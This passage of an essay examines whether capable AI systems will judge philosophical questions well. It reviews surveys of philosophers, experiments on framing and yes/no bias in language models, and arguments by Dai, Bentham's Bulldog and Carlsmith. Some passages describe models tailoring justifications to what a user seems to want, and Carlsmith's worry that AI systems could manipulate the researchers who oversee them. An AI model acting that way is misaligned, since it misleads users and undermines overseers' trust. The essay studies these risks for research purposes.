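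Yaden and Anderson found little or no evidence that personality or demographic traits predict philosophical views. This conflicts with the smaller German study that linked warmth to compatibilism, but Yaden and Anderson used only two questions for each personality trait and corrected for 70 comparisons to guard against false positives. With 314 people, a correlation below about 0.19 would not be statistically significant after that correction, so they could easily have missed weak influences.

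A few links did pass. Philosophers who were more interested in numbers tended to believe that the mind is physical and to accept consequentialism. Those with lower well-being or more mental illness were more likely to deny free will. Those who had used drugs such as psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to think morality is subjective, and those who reported a life-changing or self-transcendent experience were more likely to believe in God. These links don't show that any of the views is false. A religious experience might be evidence of God, as some philosophers argue, or the belief might have come first and shaped how the person described the experience. But it is hard to see how a person's low mood could be evidence about free will.

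Cognitive reflection also predicts some opinions. In *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023), Nick Byrd tested 1,299 philosophers and lay people. More reflective people were more likely to be atheists and to accept harming one person to save others. Most such links disappeared when he accounted for other traits, including skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking, but three remained. Less reflective people were still more likely to believe in God, and more reflective people were still more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world and that a name such as "Santa" need not refer to anything that exists.

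Philosophers' disagreements don't seem to come from one or two basic differences in outlook. Bourget and Chalmers found that belief in God was the best predictor of philosophers' other survey answers, but on average it accounted for only 3.5 percent of the variation. Ten well-chosen answers together accounted for about 12 percent. Philosophers who agree about God, morality and the nature of science can therefore still disagree about most other things.

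### Do philosophers underestimate the difficulty?

Wei Dai thinks philosophers should express more doubt in response to this disagreement. He says they often propose new solutions to ancient problems with high confidence, even when those solutions fail to convince many others. In his view, they rarely attack their own ideas in a sustained way or argue that the right attitude to a question is uncertainty, though ethics is sometimes an exception. He also says that few study philosophical reasoning itself or worry that AI systems might be bad at it. He suggests that people who find philosophy very hard may leave the profession, and that universities don't reward philosophers for admitting confusion.

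An academic philosopher who works on AI safety answered that most of his colleagues take the difficulty seriously, and that the confident tone of their papers is a stylistic convention. Another said that philosophers often give up on projects when the problems pile up, but that nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts an earlier one. He gave the public examples of Hilary Putnam, who changed his mind about scientific realism, and Wesley Salmon, who abandoned his theory of causal explanation after Philip Kitcher found counterexamples. But when Dai asked for philosophers who had turned to studying philosophical method because their original problems seemed too hard, the first philosopher couldn't name one. He also thought that few of his friends had dropped a research project because they decided it was the wrong approach.

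The surveys give each side some support. Among people who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the balance of opinion on most questions shifted by less than 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as a sign that philosophers don't often change their views, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out. More than half of respondents also said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge. But philosophers do admit ignorance when a survey lets them. About 40 percent of those who answered a question about the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, said they were undecided.

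A better test of Dai's charge would compare people's average confidence with the largest share of them who could be right. If people's confidence matches their accuracy, about 70 percent of those who are 70 percent sure are right. At most 56 percent of the philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem can be right, so if their average confidence were 80 percent, they would be overconfident by at least 24 points. "Accept" and "lean toward" are too vague for this calculation, but a survey could ask for percentages.

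### Choosing the answers for an AI system

If developers train an AI system to give the philosophical answers that experts believe, their choice of experts would often settle the answer. A panel of decision theorists would reward the system for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while a panel of undergraduates might not. Philosophers of religion would teach it that God exists, and most other philosophers would teach it that God does not exist.

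People who think they know the answer to a disputed question judge experts by whether they agree with it. Dai, who favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cites the popularity of taking both as evidence that people do a lot of bad philosophy. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author also favors taking one box, calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and speculates that other fields are smarter or healthier because fewer of their members agree with the decision theorists. Someone who favors taking both boxes could cite the same figures as evidence that expertise improves judgment.

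Developers could train a system to follow the majority of philosophers, but they wouldn't know how often its answers were right. A system that imitated a randomly chosen philosopher on the six questions above would be right at most 64 percent of the time on average. One that always gave the most popular answer could be right about all six or about none, and the survey doesn't show which. Training toward the majority view would also penalize a system for giving a correct but unpopular answer, and the system would learn to stop giving it.

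Developers can check some aspects of how a system handles contested questions. They can test whether it knows how philosophers divide on a question, whether it can state the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem in a way that supporters of that choice would accept, and whether it notices when an argument for its own side is invalid. They can also ask how confident it is. If it is 95 percent sure of its answer to a question that divides specialists almost evenly, it should be able to produce an argument or piece of evidence that they have missed, which people can then examine on its merits.

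## The same tests run on AI systems

Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to give the two orders of the trolley cases to different philosophers, so they couldn't tell which individuals would have answered differently in the other order. Researchers can give both orders to the same language model, because it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers have given it a memory. They show it the switch case first in one conversation and the push case first in another, then compare its verdicts.

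Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers should repeat each conversation many times. If a model approves of pulling the lever in 80 of 100 conversations when that case comes first, and in 60 of 100 when it comes second, the order effect is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 1,000 conversations in each order, the margin falls to about 4 points.

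### Answering "no" to opposite questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

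The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, then contradict itself by answering "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people's answers also shifted somewhat with the wording, but far less. This difference between models and people persisted when Cheung and her colleagues tested 474 more people on reworded dilemmas, and again when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

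Cheung and her colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was trained further to be a good chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was trained further on the results of psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". The text-predicting version was trained on much the same human writing, so that writing alone probably doesn't explain the chatbot's biases. Maier blames training that rewards answers people like. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that making a model more useful can also make its moral verdicts less consistent.

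A "yes" or "no" combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, and any of these could cause the contradiction. Huang (2026) varied them separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and about 1.35 million separate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when "yes" endorsed it than when "no" did. Huang traced 70 of those points to a bias toward the word "no" and 21 to a bias toward whichever answer came last, which was also "no". If the question had listed "no" first, the two biases would have opposed each other and left a gap of 49 points.

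For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, which could be chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna was 42 points more likely to endorse a course of action when that meant agreeing with the question than when it meant disagreeing. It tended to agree even when the question proposed opposing the action. This didn't show up in the ordinary test, presumably because Luna also tended to avoid the word "yes".

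### Acting and leaving things alone

The other bias that Cheung and her colleagues found, a preference for inaction, is harder to classify as an error. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *OMIT the Action* with pairs of stories like this one. A driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should say "yes" to having the friend kill it in the first version and "no" to stopping him in the second. Someone who wants the deer to live should give the opposite answers. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

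Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values, and the percentages are rounded.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Inconsistent in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 55% | 1% | 56% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 | 27% | 8% | 36% |
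| Qwen 3.5, 27 | 17% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 29% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both questions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both just as often. Most of these models favor "no" too strongly for chance to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash looks least biased in the first column, but it is less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models because it often intervenes in both versions.

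These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the dilemmas on which at least two of the five consistently favored opposite outcomes. The models said "no" to both versions of about 30 percent of these dilemmas, compared with 17 percent of dilemmas drawn at random from the whole collection. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the models with people.

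Answering "no" to both questions isn't always a mistake, either. A driver could do so on principle if she thinks she has no right to interfere with her friend's decision, or that killing is worse than letting die. Contradicting oneself about the roommate is a clearer error, since those two questions concern the same choice.

### The last argument in a conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of order in a setting closer to real use. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers swapped the order of the two reasons, and either put both in one message or spread them over two. They tested GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 dilemmas. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated every model's final answers,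 including its own, from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94 percent of the time.

Swapping the order of the two reasons changed the recommendation on whether to act in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. These figures count individual switches, which the experiments on philosophers could not measure. On average, the models leaned toward whichever reason came last, but this was statistically significant only when the two reasons arrived in separate messages.

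Some of these switches may not come from the order. Tennant and colleagues turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers, but the answers can still vary a little, and they ran each conversation only once. A user who raises an objection in a second message may also be revealing what worries her most, which a good adviser would notice. Reasons given together in one message are a weaker sign of what worries her most, and in that case the average effect was too small to detect.

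The models did well on some of the other tests. Remarks about the weather didn't change their advice, and relevant new facts generally did. But when the user said at the start what she thought she should do, without giving a reason, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved an average of 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale toward her opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

### Whether stronger models do better

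Several of these results suggest that the distortions shrink as models improve. In all three families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often, although the models may also have differed in their training. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models with prompts designed to induce an emotion. Positive emotions made the models rate acts as more acceptable, negative emotions made them rate acts as less acceptable, and up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts flipped. More capable models were less susceptible to these effects.

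The largest improvement appeared in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost unaffected by the order of the gambles and little affected by whether the amounts were gains or losses. Both strongly affected models that answer directly, such as GPT-4.1. People behaved much more like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and identified training in mathematical reasoning as a key factor. A version of Qwen 2.5 with such training behaved like the reasoning models, while the ordinary chat version did not.

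Gambles for money favor a system that is good at mathematics, because it can calculate each gamble's average payoff, which doesn't depend on the wording. Ge and colleagues' measure of gain and loss framing also counts a model as consistent if its preference between two gambles reverses when gains become losses. Someone who goes by the average payoff would reverse their preference, but someone who always prefers the safer option wouldn't, and that isn't obviously irrational. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, by contrast, a consistent person picks the same program under both wordings.

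In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models that answer directly did badly on choices of that kind. Each model could also consult a few cards with more details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. This narrowed the gap between most models' choices under the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings, but brought it within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the cards pushed models toward the safe option under both wordings.

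Reasoning helps less consistently on moral dilemmas, which have no number to calculate. In Huang's experiment, it cut the yes-no gap by 70 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 28 for the newer Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to affirm the question fell from 42 points to 22, but its ordinary yes-no gap stayed at about 8 points, so a developer who measured only that gap would have missed the improvement. Every configuration that Huang tested showed at least one distortion, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which ones. The four models that Tennant and colleagues tested also used reasoning, and their advice still depended on the order of the arguments.

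Asking a model for reasoning doesn't always produce it. At its low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5 percent of conversations, so a test that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" can end up comparing two sets of answers that were both written mostly without reasoning.

A small effect can also mean that a model is decisive rather than steady. Huang describes this with a simple formula. Let θ be how far the model leans toward an act, *m* how far the wording shifts that lean, and *s* how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing acts as its lean changes. The chance that it endorses the act is

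*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

with a plus sign for the favorable wording and a minus sign for the other. Suppose that two models are equally susceptible, with *m* = 0.2, but one is hesitant (*s* = 0.5) and the other decisive (*s* = 0.1). The wording then produces these gaps in their endorsement rates:

| Model | Clear case (θ = 0.5) | Close case (θ = 0.1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hesitant | 16 points | 20 points |
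| Decisive | 5 points | 68 points |

The decisive model looks far more reliable on clear cases and far less reliable on close ones, which are the cases philosophers mostly argue about. Huang found that Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small distortions, but was so decisive that 20 dilemmas couldn't establish how susceptible it was. A developer who tested a decisive model only on easy questions could conclude that framing didn't affect it.

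Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that even a real reduction in bias need not mean better judgment. A model's answers could be steady because it is dogmatic.

### Problems the models have read about before

Language models learn from text that includes the trolley problem, the disease problem and many papers explaining how people go wrong on them. A model may therefore repeat an answer it has read rather than judge the case. Its judgment could then look better than it is if the model repeats the advice to ignore the wording, or worse if the model repeats the usual human answers.

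One way to check whether a model is relying on a remembered answer is to change a famous problem enough that the answer no longer fits. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an original framing problem and an edited version. Jev nearly always chose the certain option, but the probabilities it assigned to the options changed considerably with the wording, and in opposite directions in the two versions. In the edited version, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 percentage points, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A general tendency to take risks to avoid losses should have appeared in both versions. Memory of the original problem is a likely explanation for the difference, although the edit may have changed something else that mattered.

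Naming a well-known dilemma in the prompt may also affect the answer. Some researchers have asked OpenAI's models about the trolley problem with prompts that begin "You know the Trolley Problem". The critique *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that this may trigger an answer the model learned in training, and includes a prompt that describes the runaway trolley without naming the problem. Huang acknowledges that the models had probably been exposed to some of the 20 dilemmas before. Prior exposure matters less when comparing two forms of the same dilemma, because the model has had the same exposure to both, but it could still have learned a fixed answer to a well-known dilemma.

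A model's sensitivity to wording also isn't necessarily the same thing as a human bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral verdicts, and concluded that earlier findings about those verdicts could not stand. Such labels would probably matter little to a person. People who read the push case first seem to condemn pulling the lever because they carry over their verdict on the push, while a model may respond to a label because of which symbols tended to follow one another in its training text. Comparing the two effect sizes can help users judge how far to trust an answer, but it gives little evidence about whether machines and people go wrong for the same reason.

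The contrast between people and models is clearer for point of view. Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign that lay people or philosophers judge a case differently when it is about "you". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial edits but highly sensitive to the story's point of view. Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable, since someone describing her own quarrel has a motive to leave things out. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is still unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

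### Averaging over orders and over wordings

Developers can remove an order effect from a model's answers without changing the model. They present the cases in every order, each time in a fresh conversation, and average the verdicts. Five cases have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, but a random sample of 400 orders gives an average within about 5 points of the true one. Researchers who ask models to choose the worse of two situations now routinely present every pair in both orders. People can't do this for themselves, because they remember the first order when they see the second.

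The average no longer depends on an arbitrary order. It can still be wrong if the verdict is mistaken in every order. Developers could also avoid the problem by putting each case in its own conversation, but then the model would never compare the cases, and comparing cases is a large part of moral philosophy.

The remedy works because the orders form a complete list and nobody has a reason to prefer one of them. There is no complete list of wordings, so an average over them depends on which ones the developer chooses. Suppose that a model chooses the safe program in 90 percent of conversations for each prompt that counts lives saved and in 30 percent for each prompt that counts deaths. One prompt of each kind gives an average of 60 percent. Three prompts about lives saved and one about deaths give 75 percent. One about lives saved and three about deaths give 45 percent, which changes the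 model's majority verdict.

Deciding which wordings are fair can itself be a philosophical question, because it requires knowing which differences between them are irrelevant. "Kill the deer" and "end the deer's suffering" describe the same act, and people who disagree about the act will disagree about which description is neutral. Averaging the two versions of Lee and colleagues' deer story is reasonable only if it doesn't matter morally whether the driver acts or stands by. Otherwise, the average mixes answers to two different questions.

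The answer format is easier to control for than the wording of the question. Huang reversed the question, the labels and the order of the options, and averaged the results over all eight combinations. Huang also let models say in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. About 97.5 percent of replies committed to one course of action, and two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored. The resulting verdicts correlated at about 0.87 with ratings the models had given on numerical scales. These methods remove distortions from the answer format, but Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so they can't show whether another description of the same facts would have changed the verdict.

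Instructing models to reason differently has given mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that models answered "no" to both versions less often when they reasoned step by step, or stated a relevant moral principle before applying it. They did so more often when they gave an answer and then argued against it, or imagined the reverse situation before answering. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to inaction early goes on to rationalize it. But the first two instructions also made models answer "yes" to both more often, so part of the gain came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

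### Philosophers' assessments and mathematics scores

All of these tests measure stability, but a philosopher needs much more than that. In a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes how he and his colleagues trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked both the model and Dennett philosophical questions, and experts often couldn't tell the model's answers from Dennett's.

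This is impressive for a system that is now several generations old, but the experiment tests imitation. Dennett had published his views for decades, and a model could produce a convincing answer by recombining them, without being able to tell whether they were right. A student who can imitate Kant perfectly isn't necessarily a good philosopher. The experiment also didn't test how a model would handle a question on which it had no one to imitate.

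Schwitzgebel expects AI philosophers to be uneven, combining superhuman skill with mistakes that look foolish to us. He borrows the phrase "strange intelligence" from his student Kendra Chilson and compares such a system to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that experts at first found bizarre. But the comparison leaves out that people could judge those moves by whether AlphaGo won. There is no such test for a bizarre philosophical argument, so it may take a long time to tell a brilliant one from a confused one.

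Readers can also overrate what a model writes. Maier mentions a study in which people rated a language model's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Tennant and colleagues see a similar weakness in MoReBench, a benchmark that grades a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas as well as its verdict. A model could write a persuasive justification for one conclusion, but could have written an equally persuasive one for the opposite conclusion if the user had seemed to want it.

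Scores on mathematics tests have risen so fast that researchers keep having to write harder problems. Open philosophical questions have no answer key, so there is no equally good measure to settle whether philosophical judgment rises with mathematical ability. The stability tests are a partial substitute, and they suggest that the link depends on the task. Mathematical training seems to have made models much more consistent about gambles, but the models that Huang and Tennant's team tested on moral dilemmas gave verdicts that varied with order or answer format, despite strong mathematical skills.

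Philosophers could grade models' papers blind, mixed with papers by people, but the value of the grades would depend on how much the graders agreed. If two philosophers' grades of the same papers correlated at 0.4, one grader's scores could correlate with a perfect measure of mathematical ability at no more than √0.4, or about 0.63, even if philosophical and mathematical ability were the same. Averaging five graders' scores would raise that limit to about 0.88. It wouldn't remove a bias they all shared, such as a preference for the style of academic philosophy, which a language model can easily learn to copy.

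## When evidence about people carries over to AI

Tests on today's AI systems can't show how a much more capable system would judge philosophical questions, so some writers reason from what we know about people. Their argument goes like this:

1. Among people, intelligence only weakly predicts philosophical judgment.
2. The capability of AI systems resembles human intelligence in the relevant way.
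3. So very capable AI systems may judge philosophical questions badly.

The claim about people is less certain than it sounds, because the closest measurements don't test philosophical judgment directly. Intelligence has a correlation of about 0.54 with performance on tasks that are mostly probability puzzles, and about zero with myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own side. The evidence does show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgment. That is enough to conclude that an intelligent AI may have bad judgment, if "may" means only that this is possible, but developers need to know how likely it is.

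The claim about AI is harder to assess. The abilities of AI systems tend to be correlated, as people's are, but perhaps for a different reason. A developer with more computing power and data can improve almost all of them at once. Developers can also train one ability intensively, as they have with mathematics, and the gains may not carry over to moral dilemmas.

If AI capability turns out to be nothing like human intelligence, the human evidence gives us no reason to expect either good or bad philosophical judgment from capable systems. Suppose someone thinks a very capable system has a 20 percent chance of good philosophical judgment if it resembles people and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. Her overall estimate is 35 percent (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50). Convincing her that the system doesn't resemble people would raise it to 50 percent.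 To go higher, she needs a positive reason to expect good judgment, which defenders of competence by default try to supply.

### Comparing species and comparing people

Unlike chimpanzees, people do philosophy, and they are far more intelligent. This suggests that a large increase in intelligence brings philosophical ability. Comparisons between individual people suggest a much weaker link, but the same linear relationship between intelligence and philosophical ability could produce both findings.

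Suppose that judgment improves by 0.3 points for every point of intelligence, and that everything else that affects judgment adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.95. In a group whose intelligence has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two is 0.3. In a group whose intelligence varies ten times as much, it is

0.3 × 10 / √(3² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.95

A given difference in intelligence has the same effect on judgment among people as it does across species. But differences in intelligence are much larger across species, so their effect there far outweighs that of everything else. This is another case of restriction of range, because the whole human species covers only a narrow range of intelligence. If AI systems come to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed chimpanzees, the comparison between species would be the better guide, and it would look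 plausible that AI systems develop good judgment by default.

But another pattern fits the same facts. Age predicts height very well in a group that includes toddlers but hardly at all among adults, because people stop growing. Philosophy might likewise require language and abstract thought, which people have and chimpanzees mostly lack, but benefit little from further intelligence. Both accounts fit what we see in chimpanzees and people, but they make opposite predictions about a system far more intelligent than any person.

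Intelligence also isn't the only difference between people and chimpanzees. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the oldest philosophical texts date from roughly the last 3,000. For 99 percent of that time, people who were probably about as intelligent as we are left no philosophy that we know of. They may have had some, since most of them lived before writing, but writing, leisure and a tradition of argument evidently made a great difference. A language model gets much of that inheritance from its training text, which supports competence by default, though it also gets the tradition's mistakes.

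### The argument from evolution

Bentham's Bulldog uses the comparison between species to argue that AI developers should eventually produce better philosophers than evolution did. Evolution favored a general ability to reason because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Answering Newcomb's problem correctly didn't help anyone have more children, so reasonable philosophers were an accidental result. Developers will aim at something much closer to philosophical competence, since they want systems that think clearly about important subjects.

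This argument assumes that people have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we know many things nobody can check. We know that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the part of the universe we can see, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with a misleading appearance of age. He also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, on which many philosophers are undecided. The argument works well for the easy examples, where almost everyone agrees, but it gives much less reason to think that general reasoning settles the contested ones.

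Evolution selected for neither philosophy nor physics, but over the past four centuries humans have made enormous progress in physics and less in philosophy. So the argument from evolution supports the claim that AI systems will have some philosophical ability, but doesn't show that this ability will keep up with their scientific ability.

People might also be good at ethics for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Moral truths may just be facts about what we would value under ideal conditions, which would explain why we have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain how we know anything about time or the existence of God. He adds that if moral truths did depend on our attitudes, AI systems would find them more easily, because one could in principle check what people would value under given conditions.

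A system may also have to be conscious to understand some questions. If it can't feel pain, for example, it may not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that systems trained on human writing will pick up many human intuitions, and that today's models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If that isn't enough, he says, people should build conscious systems to do the moral thinking. His point about training works for judgments that people have already written down, but it is less reassuring about new kinds of minds, whose pains no human has felt or described.

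He also thinks a superintelligence (an AI system far more able than any person) would presumably lack the standard human biases. For example, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a machine needn't have that limitation. Some of the tests on reasoning models fit this, but AI systems have distortions of their own, such as a preference for the word "no". A system without any of the documented human biases could still have others that nobody has looked for.

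Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He "could see things going either way" on whether general superintelligence brings exceptional philosophical ability. He is more confident that AI systems would at least get closer to the right answers than people do.

That last claim is compatible with Dai's worry, because Bentham's Bulldog compares AI's philosophical progress with humanity's, while Dai compares it with AI's scientific progress. If a system did as much science in one year as people would in a century, and as much philosophy as they would in a decade, it would be ten times faster than humanity at philosophy, so Bentham's Bulldog would be right. But its users would have to handle a hundred years of new technology with only ten years of new philosophy, as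 Dai fears.

### Being able to do philosophy and actually doing it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, separates two requirements, capability and disposition, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). An AI system has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it is inclined to do that kind rather than another. He thinks capability is the smaller problem.

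He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, when people judge whether it's acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, they extend their existing moral ideas in ways that may be peculiar to humans, and they may still care a great deal that AI systems extend them in the same way. If so, teaching a system philosophy would be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any intelligent species might arrive at the same results.

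Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of human-like philosophy "by default, eventually", because systems better than humans across the board will, by hypothesis, be better at it too. This is true by definition, since "across the board" includes philosophy, but systems could still overtake people in science and engineering before they do so in philosophy. Carlsmith acknowledges that the timing may matter a good deal, because people will use earlier systems to help make later ones safe.

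Disposition worries him more, and the human evidence gives some reason to take this seriously, since much of it concerns people who had an ability and didn't use it. Able students set their opinions aside only when told to, and philosophers who knew about framing effects were still influenced by them. Similarly, a capable AI system might know how a careful person would reason about a question but give the user a different answer because its training rewarded something else.

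Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI system that can predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser or parent will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case. The system can't always ask people where the line is, because they might not understand the situation or there might not be time. It might also foresee that people will approve if it explains the matter one way and object if it explains it another way, which the framing experiments on philosophers make plausible. It then has to decide which explanation is fair before it can ask.

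In other fields where answers are hard to check, researchers have workarounds. They can't wait to see whether a dangerous new system causes a disaster, but they can check safety arguments about less dangerous systems and grade old forecasts. Ethics has no similar workaround. Carlsmith notes that we can watch opinions change and even converge, but this doesn't show that the new consensus is right. This makes the disposition harder to train, because developers can't easily tell whether a system is doing philosophy well or only something that resembles it.

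Carlsmith suggests first building AI systems that avoid wrongs that are easy to recognize, such as killing people and lying about one's motives, and then using those systems to work on subtler questions. A well-behaved system that is unsure about something subtle can often ask, so he doesn't conclude that people must solve philosophy before they build advanced AI. However, he worries that manipulation has to be addressed early, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

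### Dai and Williamson on what philosophy is

Dai doubts that AI will even develop philosophical ability on time. He thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so he sees no reason to expect the methods that automate science to automate philosophy too. Science has at least an idealized theory of learning from evidence, called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that would produce the observations so far, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. No computer could carry out the whole calculation, but the theory gives a precise account of ideal prediction. Mathematics similarly has axioms and rules of proof. Dai has challenged people who regard philosophy as a science to produce anything comparable for it.

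The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, and *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) lists the claims that make up his view. He thinks philosophy is a science like mathematics and computer science, which are not natural sciences like chemistry. In his view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and like them it advances through the small contributions of many researchers. If he is right, there is less reason to expect AI systems to master every other science but not philosophy.

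Dai's demand for a formal theory seems too strong. Scientists made great progress for centuries before Ray Solomonoff proposed his formal theory of induction in the 1960s, and language models learned to write good prose without anyone having a formula for it. An AI system could learn philosophical method from examples in the same way. But language model developers had huge numbers of good examples and could recognize good prose when a model produced it. Written philosophy contains a lot of bad reasoning, probably a much larger share than written mathematics, and people disagree about which parts are bad.

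Williamson's classification doesn't settle the matter either. For training an AI system, whether philosophy counts as a science matters much less than whether anything shows the system that its answer was wrong. Mathematicians don't do experiments, but they have proofs. Quantum physics may be the best comparison, since the same physicists agree about the calculations, which experiments can test, and disagree about the interpretations, which experiments mostly can't. Dai therefore has reason to worry, but physics, like philosophy, has questions whose answers are hard to check.

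Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, asked why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. A commenter answered that philosophy needs regular contact with reality, because humans are "really, really bad" at long chains of abstract reasoning without it. The commenter added that founding a company had cleared up more confusions than thinking would have. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way, and the commenter replied mostly from personal experience. But if the commenter is right about why people fail, that counts against competence by default, because a more intelligent system gets no more feedback from the world about ethics than a person does.

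Dai also described an acquaintance who thinks that philosophical competence in AI won't be very hard to ensure. The acquaintance has a specific idea for ensuring it but has been too busy to publish it, so nobody else can assess whether it is good.

Philosophy's progress looks slow partly because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they have reliable methods for it, as happened with physics and logic. A question that an AI system answered convincingly might stop counting as philosophy too. The prediction that AI will lag at philosophy is therefore partly true by definition. A more useful prediction would be about particular questions, such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration.

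Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to address this dispute with an experiment. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason by different rules. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which rules work best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best. If philosophy uses the same methods as the other sciences, as Williamson believes, the plan should work fairly well.

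The plan gives developers no way to choose between systems that differ only in their starting points. Two systems might make identical forecasts, and so get the same score, while giving different answers about whether it is bad to leave a happy person uncreated. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes this risk, but doubts that anyone could get much closer to the right answers by other means.

### Would people notice?

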